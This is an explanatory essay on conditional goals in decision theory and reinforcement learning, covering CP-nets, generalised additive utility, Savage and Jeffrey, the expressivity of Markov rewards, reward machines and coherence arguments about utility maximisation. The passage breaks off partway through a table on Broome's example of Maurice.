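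Independence between attributes, which Fishburn and Wakker call conjoint independence, is a different requirement, and expected utility theory has never required it. If two bundles of goods have the same levels of some attributes, the preference between the bundles must not depend on what those levels are. The travellers' preferences violate this requirement. Many economists in the late nineteenth century added up the utilities of separate goods, but Irving Fisher recognised in 1892 that this fails when goods complement or replace each other.

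Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state the independence axiom explicitly, and Jacob Marschak and John Nash first published it in 1950. Economists of the time also used the word "independence" for additive utility over goods, which makes the confusion easier to understand. Paul Samuelson, who worked on both conditions, hesitated over the axiom for lotteries until the words "mutually exclusive" persuaded him.

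A gamble on a three-horse race has the same mathematical form as a bundle of three goods, with one payment for each possible winner. Fishburn and Wakker point out that independence between these payments is the same formal condition as independence between goods, and either one, with some technical assumptions, leads to a sum. But the gambler receives only one of the payments, while a shopper takes home every good in the bundle. The argument that alternatives can't complement each other therefore supports adding across horses but not across goods. A reader who knows only that expected utility is a sum can easily suppose that it adds up the good things in a life, which would seem to rule out goals with conditions.

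### Writing the conditions down

A full table becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes, too many for a person to assign each a utility by hand. Computer scientists who build software to help people choose have therefore looked for shorter ways to write conditional goals.

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes conditional preference networks, which need only rankings. For each attribute, the user names its "parents", the other attributes that can change her preference over its values. Then, for each combination of the parents' values, she ranks the attribute's values, all else being equal. In the network, an arrow runs from each parent to the attribute.

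One of their examples is an evening outfit. The wearer prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones, whatever else she wears. The shirt has both as parents. She wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, because a white one would look dull, and a white shirt if they differ, because a red one would look flashy. To find the best outfit, a program starts with the attributes that have no parents and follows the arrows. It picks the black jacket, then the black trousers, then the red shirt. If only the white jacket is clean, it keeps the black trousers and picks the white shirt.

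These rankings can imply more than the user stated. In another example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whatever the wine, and wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. From best to worst, her ranking is fish soup with white wine, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white. So she would rather have fish soup with the wrong wine than vegetable soup with the right one, though nobody asked her to compare them. A parent variable (here, the soup) always takes priority over its children (here, the wine) in this way.

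The second traveller fits such a network. She prefers dry weather whatever she is carrying, so the weather has no parent, and it is the parent of what she carries. The first traveller is harder to fit because she would rather it rained if she has the umbrella and stayed dry if she has the sunglasses. This isn't indifference to the weather "all else being equal", which would make an umbrella in the rain exactly as good as an umbrella in the dry. Each attribute is therefore a parent of the other, and the arrows form a loop. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every network without loops fits at least one consistent ranking, whereas a network with loops may fit none. This loop is consistent, and she can also avoid it by merging the two attributes into one with four values. A utility function can represent her preferences without difficulty.

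Rankings don't show how much better one outcome is than another, so they can't settle most choices between gambles. Checking whether a network implies that one outcome beats another can also be slow. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that some queries about loop-free networks are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

*UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) replaces the rankings with numbers. Each attribute contributes a term that depends on its own value and its parents' values, and an outcome's utility is the sum of these terms. For the second traveller, dry weather contributes 7 and rain 0. In the rain, the umbrella contributes 6 and the sunglasses 0. In dry weather, the umbrella contributes 0 and the sunglasses 3. Dry weather with sunglasses therefore gets 7 + 3 = 10, as in her table. A program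 can now compare any two outcomes by adding up their terms, and it can still find the best outcome by following the arrows.

Parents take priority over children, so when a parent changes to a better value, its term must rise by at least as much as the children's terms fall. If the weather turns dry while the second traveller has her umbrella, the weather term rises by 7 and the umbrella term falls by 6, so the condition holds. If an umbrella in the rain were worth 8 to her, she would prefer rain whenever she had the umbrella, and the condition would fail. Boutilier and colleagues give a table with utilities of 9 and 8 in the matched cells and 1 and 2 in the others. Like the first traveller's table, it fits no network of this kind until the user merges the two attributes.

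### Overlapping factors

Generalised additive independence, a model that Peter Fishburn introduced, drops both the arrows and the priority rule. The utility function is a sum of factors, each of which depends on a small group of attributes, and the groups may overlap. Suppose the traveller also has to choose between a picnic and a café, and wants the picnic only if it is dry. Her utility could be

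u = f(weather, item) + g(weather, lunch).

The weather affects the value of both the item and the lunch, but in any given weather the item makes no difference to the value of the lunch. Bacchus and Grove call this conditional additive independence. The coin-toss test still applies, with the weather held constant. On a rainy day, for example, she must be indifferent between a coin toss that gives her either "umbrella and picnic" or "sunglasses and café" and one that gives her either "umbrella and café" or "sunglasses and picnic".

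Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, give Fishburn's general result that a utility function can be written as a sum of factors, one for each group of attributes, if and only if the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that assign the same probabilities to the combinations of values within each group. The agent can still care which values occur together within a group.

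For example, if the 20 yes-or-no attributes are grouped as 1–2–3, 2–3–4 and so on up to 18–19–20, there are 18 groups with 8 combinations each. The agent then needs 18 × 8 = 144 numbers instead of 1,048,576. Each attribute can still reverse the agent's preference over its neighbours.

Even 144 numbers are more than necessary, because neighbouring groups share two attributes. For each of the four combinations of shared values, one can add a constant to one factor and subtract it from the next without changing the total. With 17 overlaps, this removes 17 × 4 = 68 numbers and leaves 76. Because constants can be shifted this way, one cannot infer a preference from a single factor. Braziunas and Boutilier show this with a factor that has the values 10 and 5 for two combinations. Moving value to and from a neighbouring factor changes them to 5 and 10, while the agent's utility for every complete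 outcome stays the same.

Fishburn's solution is to choose a default value for each attribute and ask only about complete outcomes. If the default item is the sunglasses and the default lunch is the café, then

u(weather, item, lunch) = u(weather, item, café) + u(weather, sunglasses, lunch) − u(weather, sunglasses, café).

The subtraction prevents the weather from counting twice. But people find it hard to judge complete outcomes with many attributes, so Braziunas and Boutilier designed a procedure in which most questions concern only a few attributes at a time. It was fast enough for interactive use on a problem with 26 attributes.

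The factored form can represent any utility function, since a single group containing every attribute is the full table. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) places most realistic problems between that extreme and a simple sum with one term for each attribute. This generality can make the model hard to work with. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, studied a subclass in which attributes interact at most in pairs. Their way of splitting up the utility function reduces the complexity of optimisation problems from exponential to quadratic.

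### When the state of the world changes what things are worth

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage set out to derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. He distinguished states of the world, which the agent can't control, from outcomes, which it cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state. If the agent's preferences between acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they fit expected utility with exactly one probability function and with utilities that are unique up to a change of scale.

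One of Savage's axioms, State Neutrality, requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state. If the only outcomes are "I have an umbrella" and "I have sunglasses", and the weather is the state, both travellers violate it. The usual repair is to include the weather in the outcome, as in the tables. But Savage also requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who likes lemonade better on hot days. Once "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the agent must have preferences over an act that produces this outcome when the weather is cold. More detailed outcomes create more of these impossible acts, and it's hard to see why a rational agent should have preferences about them.

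Another of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, is the counterpart of independence for lotteries. It requires that a choice between two acts not depend on states in which both have the same outcome. The axiom allows an outcome's value to change with the state. Fishburn and Wakker explain that, given standard technical assumptions and at least three possible events, it implies only that an act's value is a sum with one term for each event. Each term can be the event's probability multiplied by a utility function that applies only in that event.

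An observer can then infer the products from a person's choices, but can't tell how much of each product is belief and how much is value. Suppose a woman would rather win $10 if it rains than $10 if it stays dry. She may think rain is more likely, or she may have more use for the money in the rain because she will need a taxi. If her choices between bets show that she gives a dollar in the rain a weight of 0.6 and a dollar in dry weather a weight of 0.4, at least three explanations fit.

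| Her probability of rain | Value of a dollar in rain | Value of a dollar in dry weather | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

All three women in the table would make the same choice between any two bets on the weather. They can all satisfy State Neutrality, since each prefers more money to less whether or not it rains. Savage's theorem gives a probability of 60 per cent only because his representation assigns a dollar the same utility in every state. To find out whether this assumption is true, an observer needs other evidence, such as the forecast each woman would give with nothing at stake.

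### Jeffrey's averages

Richard Jeffrey's theory, which he published in 1965, does without the division into acts, states and outcomes. Beliefs and desires both concern propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the umbrella", and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if p is true:

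Des(p) = Des(p₁)P(p₁ | p) + … + Des(pₙ)P(pₙ | p).

Here p₁ to pₙ are different ways for p to be true, and if p is true, exactly one of them holds. If the second traveller thinks the chance of rain is 40 per cent whatever she carries, taking the umbrella has a desirability of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.6. Taking the sunglasses has a desirability of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she takes the umbrella.

The same formula gives a value to rain. If she has her umbrella on nine rainy days out of ten, the desirability of rain is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4, and this desirability falls if she becomes more forgetful. The theory doesn't need a final level of outcomes, because she could divide "I have the umbrella and it rains" again according to whether the wind is strong. It also doesn't need State Neutrality or preferences over impossible acts, since she only has to rank propositions that she thinks could be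 true.

Jeffrey's probabilities can also depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a smoker who is deciding whether to quit and cares about how long she will live. Savage can't use her lifespan as the state, because the sure-thing principle is plausible only if her choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the states. He has to use something like her body's tendency to react to smoke. Jeffrey can use the probability of each lifespan given that she smokes and given that she quits. Critics object that Jeffrey's formula judges an act by what it indicates as well as by what it causes. If a gene caused both a taste for smoking and early death, and smoking itself were harmless, quitting could still score higher under the formula.

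The central axiom of Jeffrey's theory is Averaging. If two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" can't be more desirable than the better of the two or less desirable than the worse. For example, a holiday in either Bangkok or Cardiff can't be more desirable than the better of those two holidays. Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that preferences satisfying Averaging and several other conditions fit Jeffrey's formula. One of those conditions, Impartiality, helps identify propositions that the agent considers equally probable, and Jeffrey admitted that it "is there because we need it".

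Bolker's theorem doesn't separate beliefs from values either. The same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ even on which of two propositions is more likely. Many economists consider this a serious defect, because they think choices are the only evidence of what someone believes. The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right on this point, since reasonable conditions on a person's preferences shouldn't be enough to determine her beliefs. He suggests adding conditions on her judgements about which propositions are more likely. With suitable conditions, only one probability function fits, and her desirabilities are fixed up to the choice of scale.

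## Goals that depend on what happened before

A goal can also depend on the past. Suppose a robot should deliver a parcel only if the depot light was green when the robot collected it, and should otherwise take it back. At the customer's door, the light is out of sight and may have changed. The right choice therefore depends on the robot's history, the full sequence of its situations and actions so far. Expected utility theory can treat each history as an outcome and assign it a utility.

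| | Delivers the parcel | Takes it back |
|---|---|---|
| Collected on green | 1 | 0 |
| Collected on red | −1 | 0 |

This is another conditional goal, and it satisfies all four axioms. It causes problems in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, because the usual way of writing goals there can express fewer goals than a utility function over histories.

### Rewards that add up

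Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. The designer adds a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, but on nothing earlier. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

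G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and its value is the expected total G if the agent follows it.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that this format makes computation much easier. Because rewards add up, the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, so a program can build the solution to a long problem out of solutions to short ones. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton made a bolder claim, the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal.

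Markov reward functions are a much narrower format than utility functions over whole histories. For example, a cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall, starting in the kitchen, and either sweeps or mops on each visit. A Markov reward function for this robot consists of four numbers, one for each job in each room. After ten visits, the robot has had one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, and a utility function can assign any number to each of them.

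### Opposite actions

Suppose the designer wants the robot to sweep one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which room gets which. Let Kₛ be the discounted total the robot earns in the kitchen if it always sweeps there, and Kₘ the total if it always mops there. Hₛ and Hₘ are the corresponding totals for the hall.

| Policy | Value | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep kitchen, mop hall | Kₛ + Hₘ | Yes |
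| Mop kitchen, sweep hall | Kₘ + Hₛ | Yes |
| Sweep both | Kₛ + Hₛ | No |
| Mop both | Kₘ + Hₘ | No |

The values of the two wanted policies add up to Kₛ + Kₘ + Hₛ + Hₘ, and so do the values of the two unwanted ones. If both wanted policies had higher values than both unwanted ones, the wanted policies' total would be larger, so no Markov reward expresses this task. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot gets a reward of 1 for sweeping the kitchen and 1 for mopping the hall. One wanted policy is worth 10 and the other is worth 0, while the unwanted policies are worth 5.26 and 4.74. Additively separable utility failed in the umbrella and weather example for the same reason.

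This is a domestic version of an example in Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three things a designer might mean by a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should have higher values than every other policy (in a stricter version, they must also tie for best);
- a partial ordering of policies, which can separate great behaviour from tolerable and terrible behaviour and leave some pairs unranked;
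- a partial ordering of histories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point within twenty".

For each of the three kinds, they use the opposite-actions task to prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho restate the result as if every environment had such a task, which is too strong. In an environment with only one state, a policy is a choice of action, so a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies.

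The sum in the table relies on the robot changing rooms whatever it does. Abel and colleagues show that the task remains impossible when the robot's actions affect where it goes next. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state makes it better there and no worse anywhere else. But the two wanted policies differ in both rooms, so changing either one in a single room produces an unwanted policy. So if either wanted policy is not optimal, some unwanted policy is at least as good. If both are optimal, sweeping and mopping are equally good in each room, so the unwanted policies are optimal too.

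A robot on a grid that should "always move in the same direction", whichever direction that is, faces the same obstacle.

### Checking whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or establish that there is none. For each relevant policy, the algorithm calculates how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the unknown rewards. Requiring one policy to have a higher value than another therefore gives a linear inequality, and linear programming can find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare them with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, because if the acceptable policies have higher values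 than those, they also have higher values than all the rest. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The method also works for several environments at once, but a task that has a suitable reward in each environment may have no single reward that suits them all. This can happen when, for instance, an action keeps the agent in place in one environment and moves it away in another.

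Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting. Their standard environment had a discount factor of 0.95, four states and three actions, which allow 3⁴ = 81 policies. They varied six features, including the number of states, the number of actions and the number of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 tasks had no suitable reward. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and it was lower when they had to tie for best. The opposite-actions task is therefore not an isolated case, but people don't choose their goals at random, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a designer would run into the problem.

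In another experiment, an agent that slipped sideways on 35 per cent of its moves learned to cross a small grid containing a goal and a fire. The task allowed two policies, both very cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs of 250 short episodes, an agent trained with a reward from the algorithm quickly learned to match one of these policies exactly. An agent trained with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire did not quite match either, because that reward makes other, less cautious policies optimal.

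### The fifth axiom

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues asked what conditions preferences must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They started with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history can be assigned a utility. The reward for a new step can then be defined as the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that came before, so the rewards need not be Markov, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to calculate them.

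For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add one axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Let t be a single step, and let t·A mean that t happens first and lottery A follows. They state the axiom as an indifference between two mixtures of lotteries, which in terms of utilities comes to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. Putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the gap between them or close it, but it can't reverse it. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, the equation becomes

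u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A),

which is a reward for the step plus the discounted utility of whatever follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward, with a discount of this kind, represents them.

The new axiom rules out many ordinary goals. The designer of the cleaning robot violates it, because mopping the hall is better after sweeping the kitchen and worse after mopping the kitchen. The axiom also prevents a step from making what follows matter more, since γ(t) can't exceed 1. For example, passing an audition can't make a musician care more about how well next week's concert goes. Without this upper limit, the axiom is equivalent to memorylessness, which requires the agent to rank possible futures in the same way whatever has happened, except after events that make it indifferent to everything that follows. *Optimizing Return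 Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version with the same discount for every step, which matches common practice but excludes still more goals.

The older axioms still exclude incomparable histories, circular preferences and absolute priorities, and independence also excludes goals that set a limit on an average.

Bowling and colleagues also need assumptions about how preferences over histories lead to preferences over policies. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, it always gives a lottery over histories that is at least as good. Two policies that produce the same histories must therefore rank equally, which rules out another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which the designer cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Under this definition, if two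 policies alternate forever in which one gives the better lottery, neither ranks above the other.

The fifth axiom is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality and makes more sense as a test of whether the state records enough of the past. Someone who violates only that axiom still maximises expected utility over histories, and her plans can stay consistent over time. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the example of people who form habits, so that consuming more today changes how much they get out of the same consumption tomorrow. Its axioms allow this, while requiring that a person always agree with her later self once she knows the next state.

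### Adding memory to the state

If the state records too little, the designer can add to it. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced a convenient way to do this, called a reward machine. It is a finite automaton, which has a limited number of internal states and moves between them when certain events occur. It outputs a reward with each move. The delivery robot needs a machine with three states.

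| Machine's state | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Robot collects a parcel on green | 0 | Green parcel |
| Empty | Robot collects a parcel on red | 0 | Red parcel |
| Green parcel | Robot delivers it | 1 | Empty |
| Green parcel | Robot takes it back | 0 | Empty |
| Red parcel | Robot delivers it | −1 | Empty |
| Red parcel | Robot takes it back | 0 | Empty |

All other events leave the machine as it is and give no reward.

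Suppose the robot must collect every parcel, whatever the light. If its state at the door is just "at the door with a parcel", a Markov reward makes delivery better than return for all parcels or for none. Adding the machine's state separates "at the door with a green parcel" from "at the door with a red parcel", so delivering can earn 1 in one and −1 in the other. This reward is Markov because it depends only on the current expanded state.

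The robot needs access to this memory too. Suppose the light is green for 60 per cent of parcels and rewards aren't discounted. A robot that can't remember the colour earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per parcel if it always delivers and 0 if it never does. A robot that can read the machine's state delivers only the green parcels and earns an average of 0.6 per parcel.

Memory also solves the cleaning problem. If the state includes the robot's last action, the designer can give the robot a reward of 1 whenever its new action differs from the last one. With γ = 0.9, both wanted policies are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and both unwanted ones are worth 0.

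*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes a simulated office where an agent must complete three errands in a set order, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. A reward machine for this task only has to track how many errands are done. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), standard learning algorithms work once the machine supplies the missing memory, and they can learn faster by exploiting its structure. The same paper extends ordinary reward machines, which can only give out fixed numbers, to represent noisy rewards. This matters for inferring a machine from observed rewards but less for expressing goals, since only the average of a noisy reward affects the choices of an agent that maximises an expected total.

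Reward machines can express every goal that Markov rewards can. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes what they add as rewards that depend on a finite number of features of the history. The number of machine states can grow quickly. If a robot carries ten parcels, each in one of two colours, it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 machine states to track the colour of every parcel. No finite machine can handle "deliver as many parcels today as yesterday" if yesterday's number has no limit.

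A designer can always define the state as the entire history. The subtraction that Bowling and colleagues use then turns any utility function over histories of limited length into a Markov reward. But the agent never returns to the same state, so it can't learn from repetition. Rewards of this kind are also so flexible that, for any policy, at least one of them makes it optimal.

### Caution, and keeping options open

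Some goals require an agent to remember a quantity, such as how much reward it has collected. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider an agent that would rather have a reliable 5 units of reward than an even chance of 11 or nothing. Expected utility theory can easily represent this preference, for example by making the agent's utility the square root of its total reward. Starting from zero, the safe option then has an expected utility of √5 ≈ 2.24, and the gamble ½√11 ≈ 1.66. If the agent has already collected 100 units, however, the safe option gives √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble gives ½√111 + ½√100 ≈ 10.27, so it should gamble. The options are the same in both cases, but the better choice depends on the running total.

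A Markov reward can't depend on the running total. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards always agree on which of two histories has the larger total, for all conceivable histories, and γ is at least 0.5, then the totals differ only by a change of scale. No Markov reward can therefore have totals equal to the square root or the logarithm of another's. Skalse and Abate note an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state, so the state already records the history. In other environments, the designer can add the running total to the state and reward each step by the increase in the total's square root. Ávila Pires and colleagues study agents with this kind of addition to the state, which can also pursue goals such as keeping a total within a certain range.

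Skalse and Abate also discuss modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done, such as "always be able to return to where you started". The agent never has to go back, so a record of what it did may not show whether it obeyed. For any one environment, a designer who knows which states allow a return can penalise the others with an ordinary Markov reward. But no single Markov reward ranks policies correctly in every environment, unless the modal condition makes no real difference. This limit also comes from the reward format, because a utility function can account for lost options if the descriptions of outcomes include them.

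### Goals that memory can't rescue

Other goals conflict with expected utility itself. Suppose a delivery firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping the average delay to at most ten minutes. Plan A delivers 5 parcels with no delay, and plan B delivers 10 with a twenty-minute delay. The firm prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the plan goes ahead or the firm closes for the day, with no deliveries and no delays. B then averages 5 deliveries and a ten-minute delay, which is within the limit, while A averages only 2.5 deliveries. The firm now prefers B, so it violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity. A utility function can penalise delay within each history, however harshly, but it can't limit the average across histories.

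Penalising unpredictability has the same problem, though it is sometimes hard to see when the agent has memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it picks whichever number it didn't get, so that its total is always 1. An agent with memory that maximises expected utility would make the same choices if its utility function peaked at a total of 1. But an agent that ranks lotteries by the mean minus the variance still violates independence. It is indifferent between a certain 0 and an even chance of 0 or 2, as both score 0. If a coin toss might replace either option with a certain 2, the scores become 0 and 0.75, so the agent now prefers the second option.

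Skalse and Abate prove a related result for agents with several rewards, such as one for speed and one for safety. If a rule ranks policies by their expected totals on each reward, a single Markov reward can reproduce that ranking only if some weighted sum of the totals gives the same ranking. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot rank policies by their lowest expected total, by how many minimum standards they meet, or by strict priority, where less important rewards only break ties.

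The result allows an agent to care about its worst score, for example through a utility function that takes the worst score within each history. Suppose one history scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, and another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety. This function gives a fair coin toss between them a utility of 0, because both histories have a worst score of 0. It satisfies all four axioms and needs only enough memory to keep track of the scores. A rule that uses the worst expected score violates independence, because it gives the toss 5 even though it gives each history 0.

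Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because learning in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. If a designer only needs one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy gives a fixed action for each state, some Markov reward makes it optimal.

Using several rewards at once can express more tasks than using one. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) sets a minimum for the expected total of each reward and accepts any policy that meets them all. For the cleaning robot, mopping could earn 1 on one reward and −1 on the other, with minimums of 2 and −8, so the discounted amount of mopping must be between 2 and 8. Mopping one room gives 4.74 or 5.26, which passes. Mopping neither gives 0 and mopping both gives 10, so those policies fail. Miura proves that this method can pick out any set of acceptable deterministic policies,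 provided that no unacceptable policy leads to the same expected pattern of states and actions as an acceptable one. But a robot that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to sweep both rooms or mop both has an expected total of 5, so it passes too, although it is certain to do something the designer doesn't want. Under the reward that depends on the previous action, this robot gets 0.

Absolute priorities violate only continuity, and Hausner's ordered list of utility functions can represent them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that if such preferences are also memoryless, each reward becomes a list of numbers in the same order of priority. The paper's main example is an outcome so unsafe that any chance of it outweighs any other gain. The agent first minimises the probability of this outcome and considers ordinary reward only to choose between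 equally safe policies. A single number can't reproduce this priority. If the unsafe outcome has a utility of −1,000,000, an agent will risk a one-in-two-million chance of it to gain a single unit.

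## Whether any behaviour counts as maximising utility

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a one-line construction of a utility function over histories that makes any chosen policy optimal. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be the agent's next action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise,

and add up the values over time. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the most any step can give. By this standard, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches is a perfect maximiser, because its utility function rewards exactly the twitches it makes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, notes that others had made the observation before Shah.

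The formula needs a correction, which a commenter on Shah's essay supplied. Suppose a machine's policy is to press a Stop button, which ends the run. If it pressed Go instead, it would run for ten more steps, and its policy would be to blink a light at each step. Pressing Stop earns a total of 1, while pressing Go earns 0 but lets the machine earn 10 by blinking ten times. An agent that maximises U would therefore press Go instead of following the policy.

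The correction is to keep utility at 0 permanently once the agent departs from the policy. Stop is then worth 1 and Go is worth 0. Shah replied that he had assumed endless runs, in which a departure can't give the agent extra steps.

But the corrected function stops favouring blinking if the machine presses Go by accident, because everything the machine does afterwards scores 0. Scoring each step 0 if it follows the policy and −1 if it departs from it avoids both this problem and the original one. The policy then scores 0 however long the run lasts, no other policy can score more, and returning to the policy is still the best response to a slip.

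### A function as long as the policy

Anyone who knows the policy can calculate U(h, a) by checking whether the policy takes action a after h, and can recover the policy from U by finding the action that scores 1 after h. A few fixed lines of code turn either description into the other, so the two have almost the same description length, which is the number of bits needed to write a description down.

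For example, the cleaning robot that sweeps or mops on each of ten visits can make a choice after any of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 histories. An arbitrary policy takes 1,023 bits to write down, one for each history, and so does its utility function. The policy "always sweep" takes a few words, and its utility function takes only a few more. Neither utility function helps anyone predict the robot, because writing it down requires already knowing what the robot will do.

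The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content despite this construction, because preferences between lotteries can violate its axioms. But an agent never faces most of the choices the theorem covers. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that these preferences are all held at a single moment, and that the outcomes are mutually exclusive, so only one of them ever occurs. An observer who watches one history learns only that the agent chose it over the others, which no axiom forbids. Even for preferences between lotteries, whether they violate the axioms depends on what counts as an outcome. The choices in the Allais paradox, for example, violate them when the outcomes are sums of money.

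### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who would like an apple but takes nothing if the basket holds only one, because taking the last apple would be rude. If the basket holds two, she takes one. Her preference is menu-dependent, meaning that whether she prefers an apple to nothing depends on what else is available. No utilities for "an apple" and "nothing" fit both choices, because "nothing" would need the higher utility in the first case and "an apple" would need it in the second.

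Describing the outcomes in more detail solves the problem. If taking the last apple has a utility of 0, taking no apple has a utility of 1, and taking an apple while leaving another has a utility of 2, the guest maximises utility at both dinners.

The same repair works for Allais's choosers if they expect to regret a loss. In the version with a hundred tickets, nothing, $2,400 and $2,500 could have utilities of 0, 0.96 and 1, while getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 could have a utility of −1. The certain $2,400 is then worth 0.96 and the alternative gamble 0.9536. In the other pair, the riskier gamble is worth 0.33 and the safer one 0.3264, so the popular choices maximise expected utility in both pairs.

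Regret can't explain every case. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who faces these choices near the end of her life. The draw will take place after her death, and the money will go to her children, who will never hear about the gamble. Nobody will be able to regret the choice, but she may still prefer the safe option when there is one. If so, she presumably cares about avoidable risk itself, and getting nothing after turning down the safe option should be described as "nothing, after taking an avoidable risk". The other pair of gambles has no safe option, so getting nothing there is a different outcome.

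An obvious objection is that this makes the theory vacuous. For any pattern of behaviour, one can imagine an agent whose basic desire is to behave that way. The textbook accepts this, but replies that scientific hypotheses can generally be tested only together with background assumptions. If we assume that players in a world chess tournament want to win and know where the pieces are, then a player who gives away her queen for nothing is not maximising expected utility. This is a good reply for people, whose desires are often obvious from other evidence. It helps much less with the twitching robot, because nobody has independent evidence of what it wants, or whether it wants anything.

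Economists usually avoid the objection by letting outcomes specify only who owns which goods. They can then derive results such as the law of demand (people buy less of a good when its price rises). But they also have to say that a mother who tosses a coin to be fair to her children violates the theory.

Including fairness in the outcome also breaks von Neumann's method of measuring utility. To measure how much the mother with one treat for Abbie and Ben values "Abbie gets it because I picked her", the method may need a lottery between that outcome and "Ben gets it because I picked him". Such a lottery is impossible, because chance would have to produce a result that came about by her choice and not by chance. She can hardly have a preference about it, so the completeness axiom becomes implausible. If she leaves such lotteries unranked, the other axioms lose most of their support. *Belief,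 Desire, and Rational Choice* calls this a real drawback, since it removes both a popular definition of utility and a popular argument for maximising it. Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem by ranking propositions instead of lotteries.

### Which differences count?

The philosopher John Broome uses the example of Maurice, whose preferences seem circular, to show how far redescription can go. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go climbing.

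Suppose each outcome includes the option he turned down. Maurice's three choices now involve six outcomes:

| Chosen outcome | Rejected outcome |
|---|---|
| Rome, turning down the mountains | The mountains, turning down Rome |
| Home, turning down Rome | Rome, turning down home |
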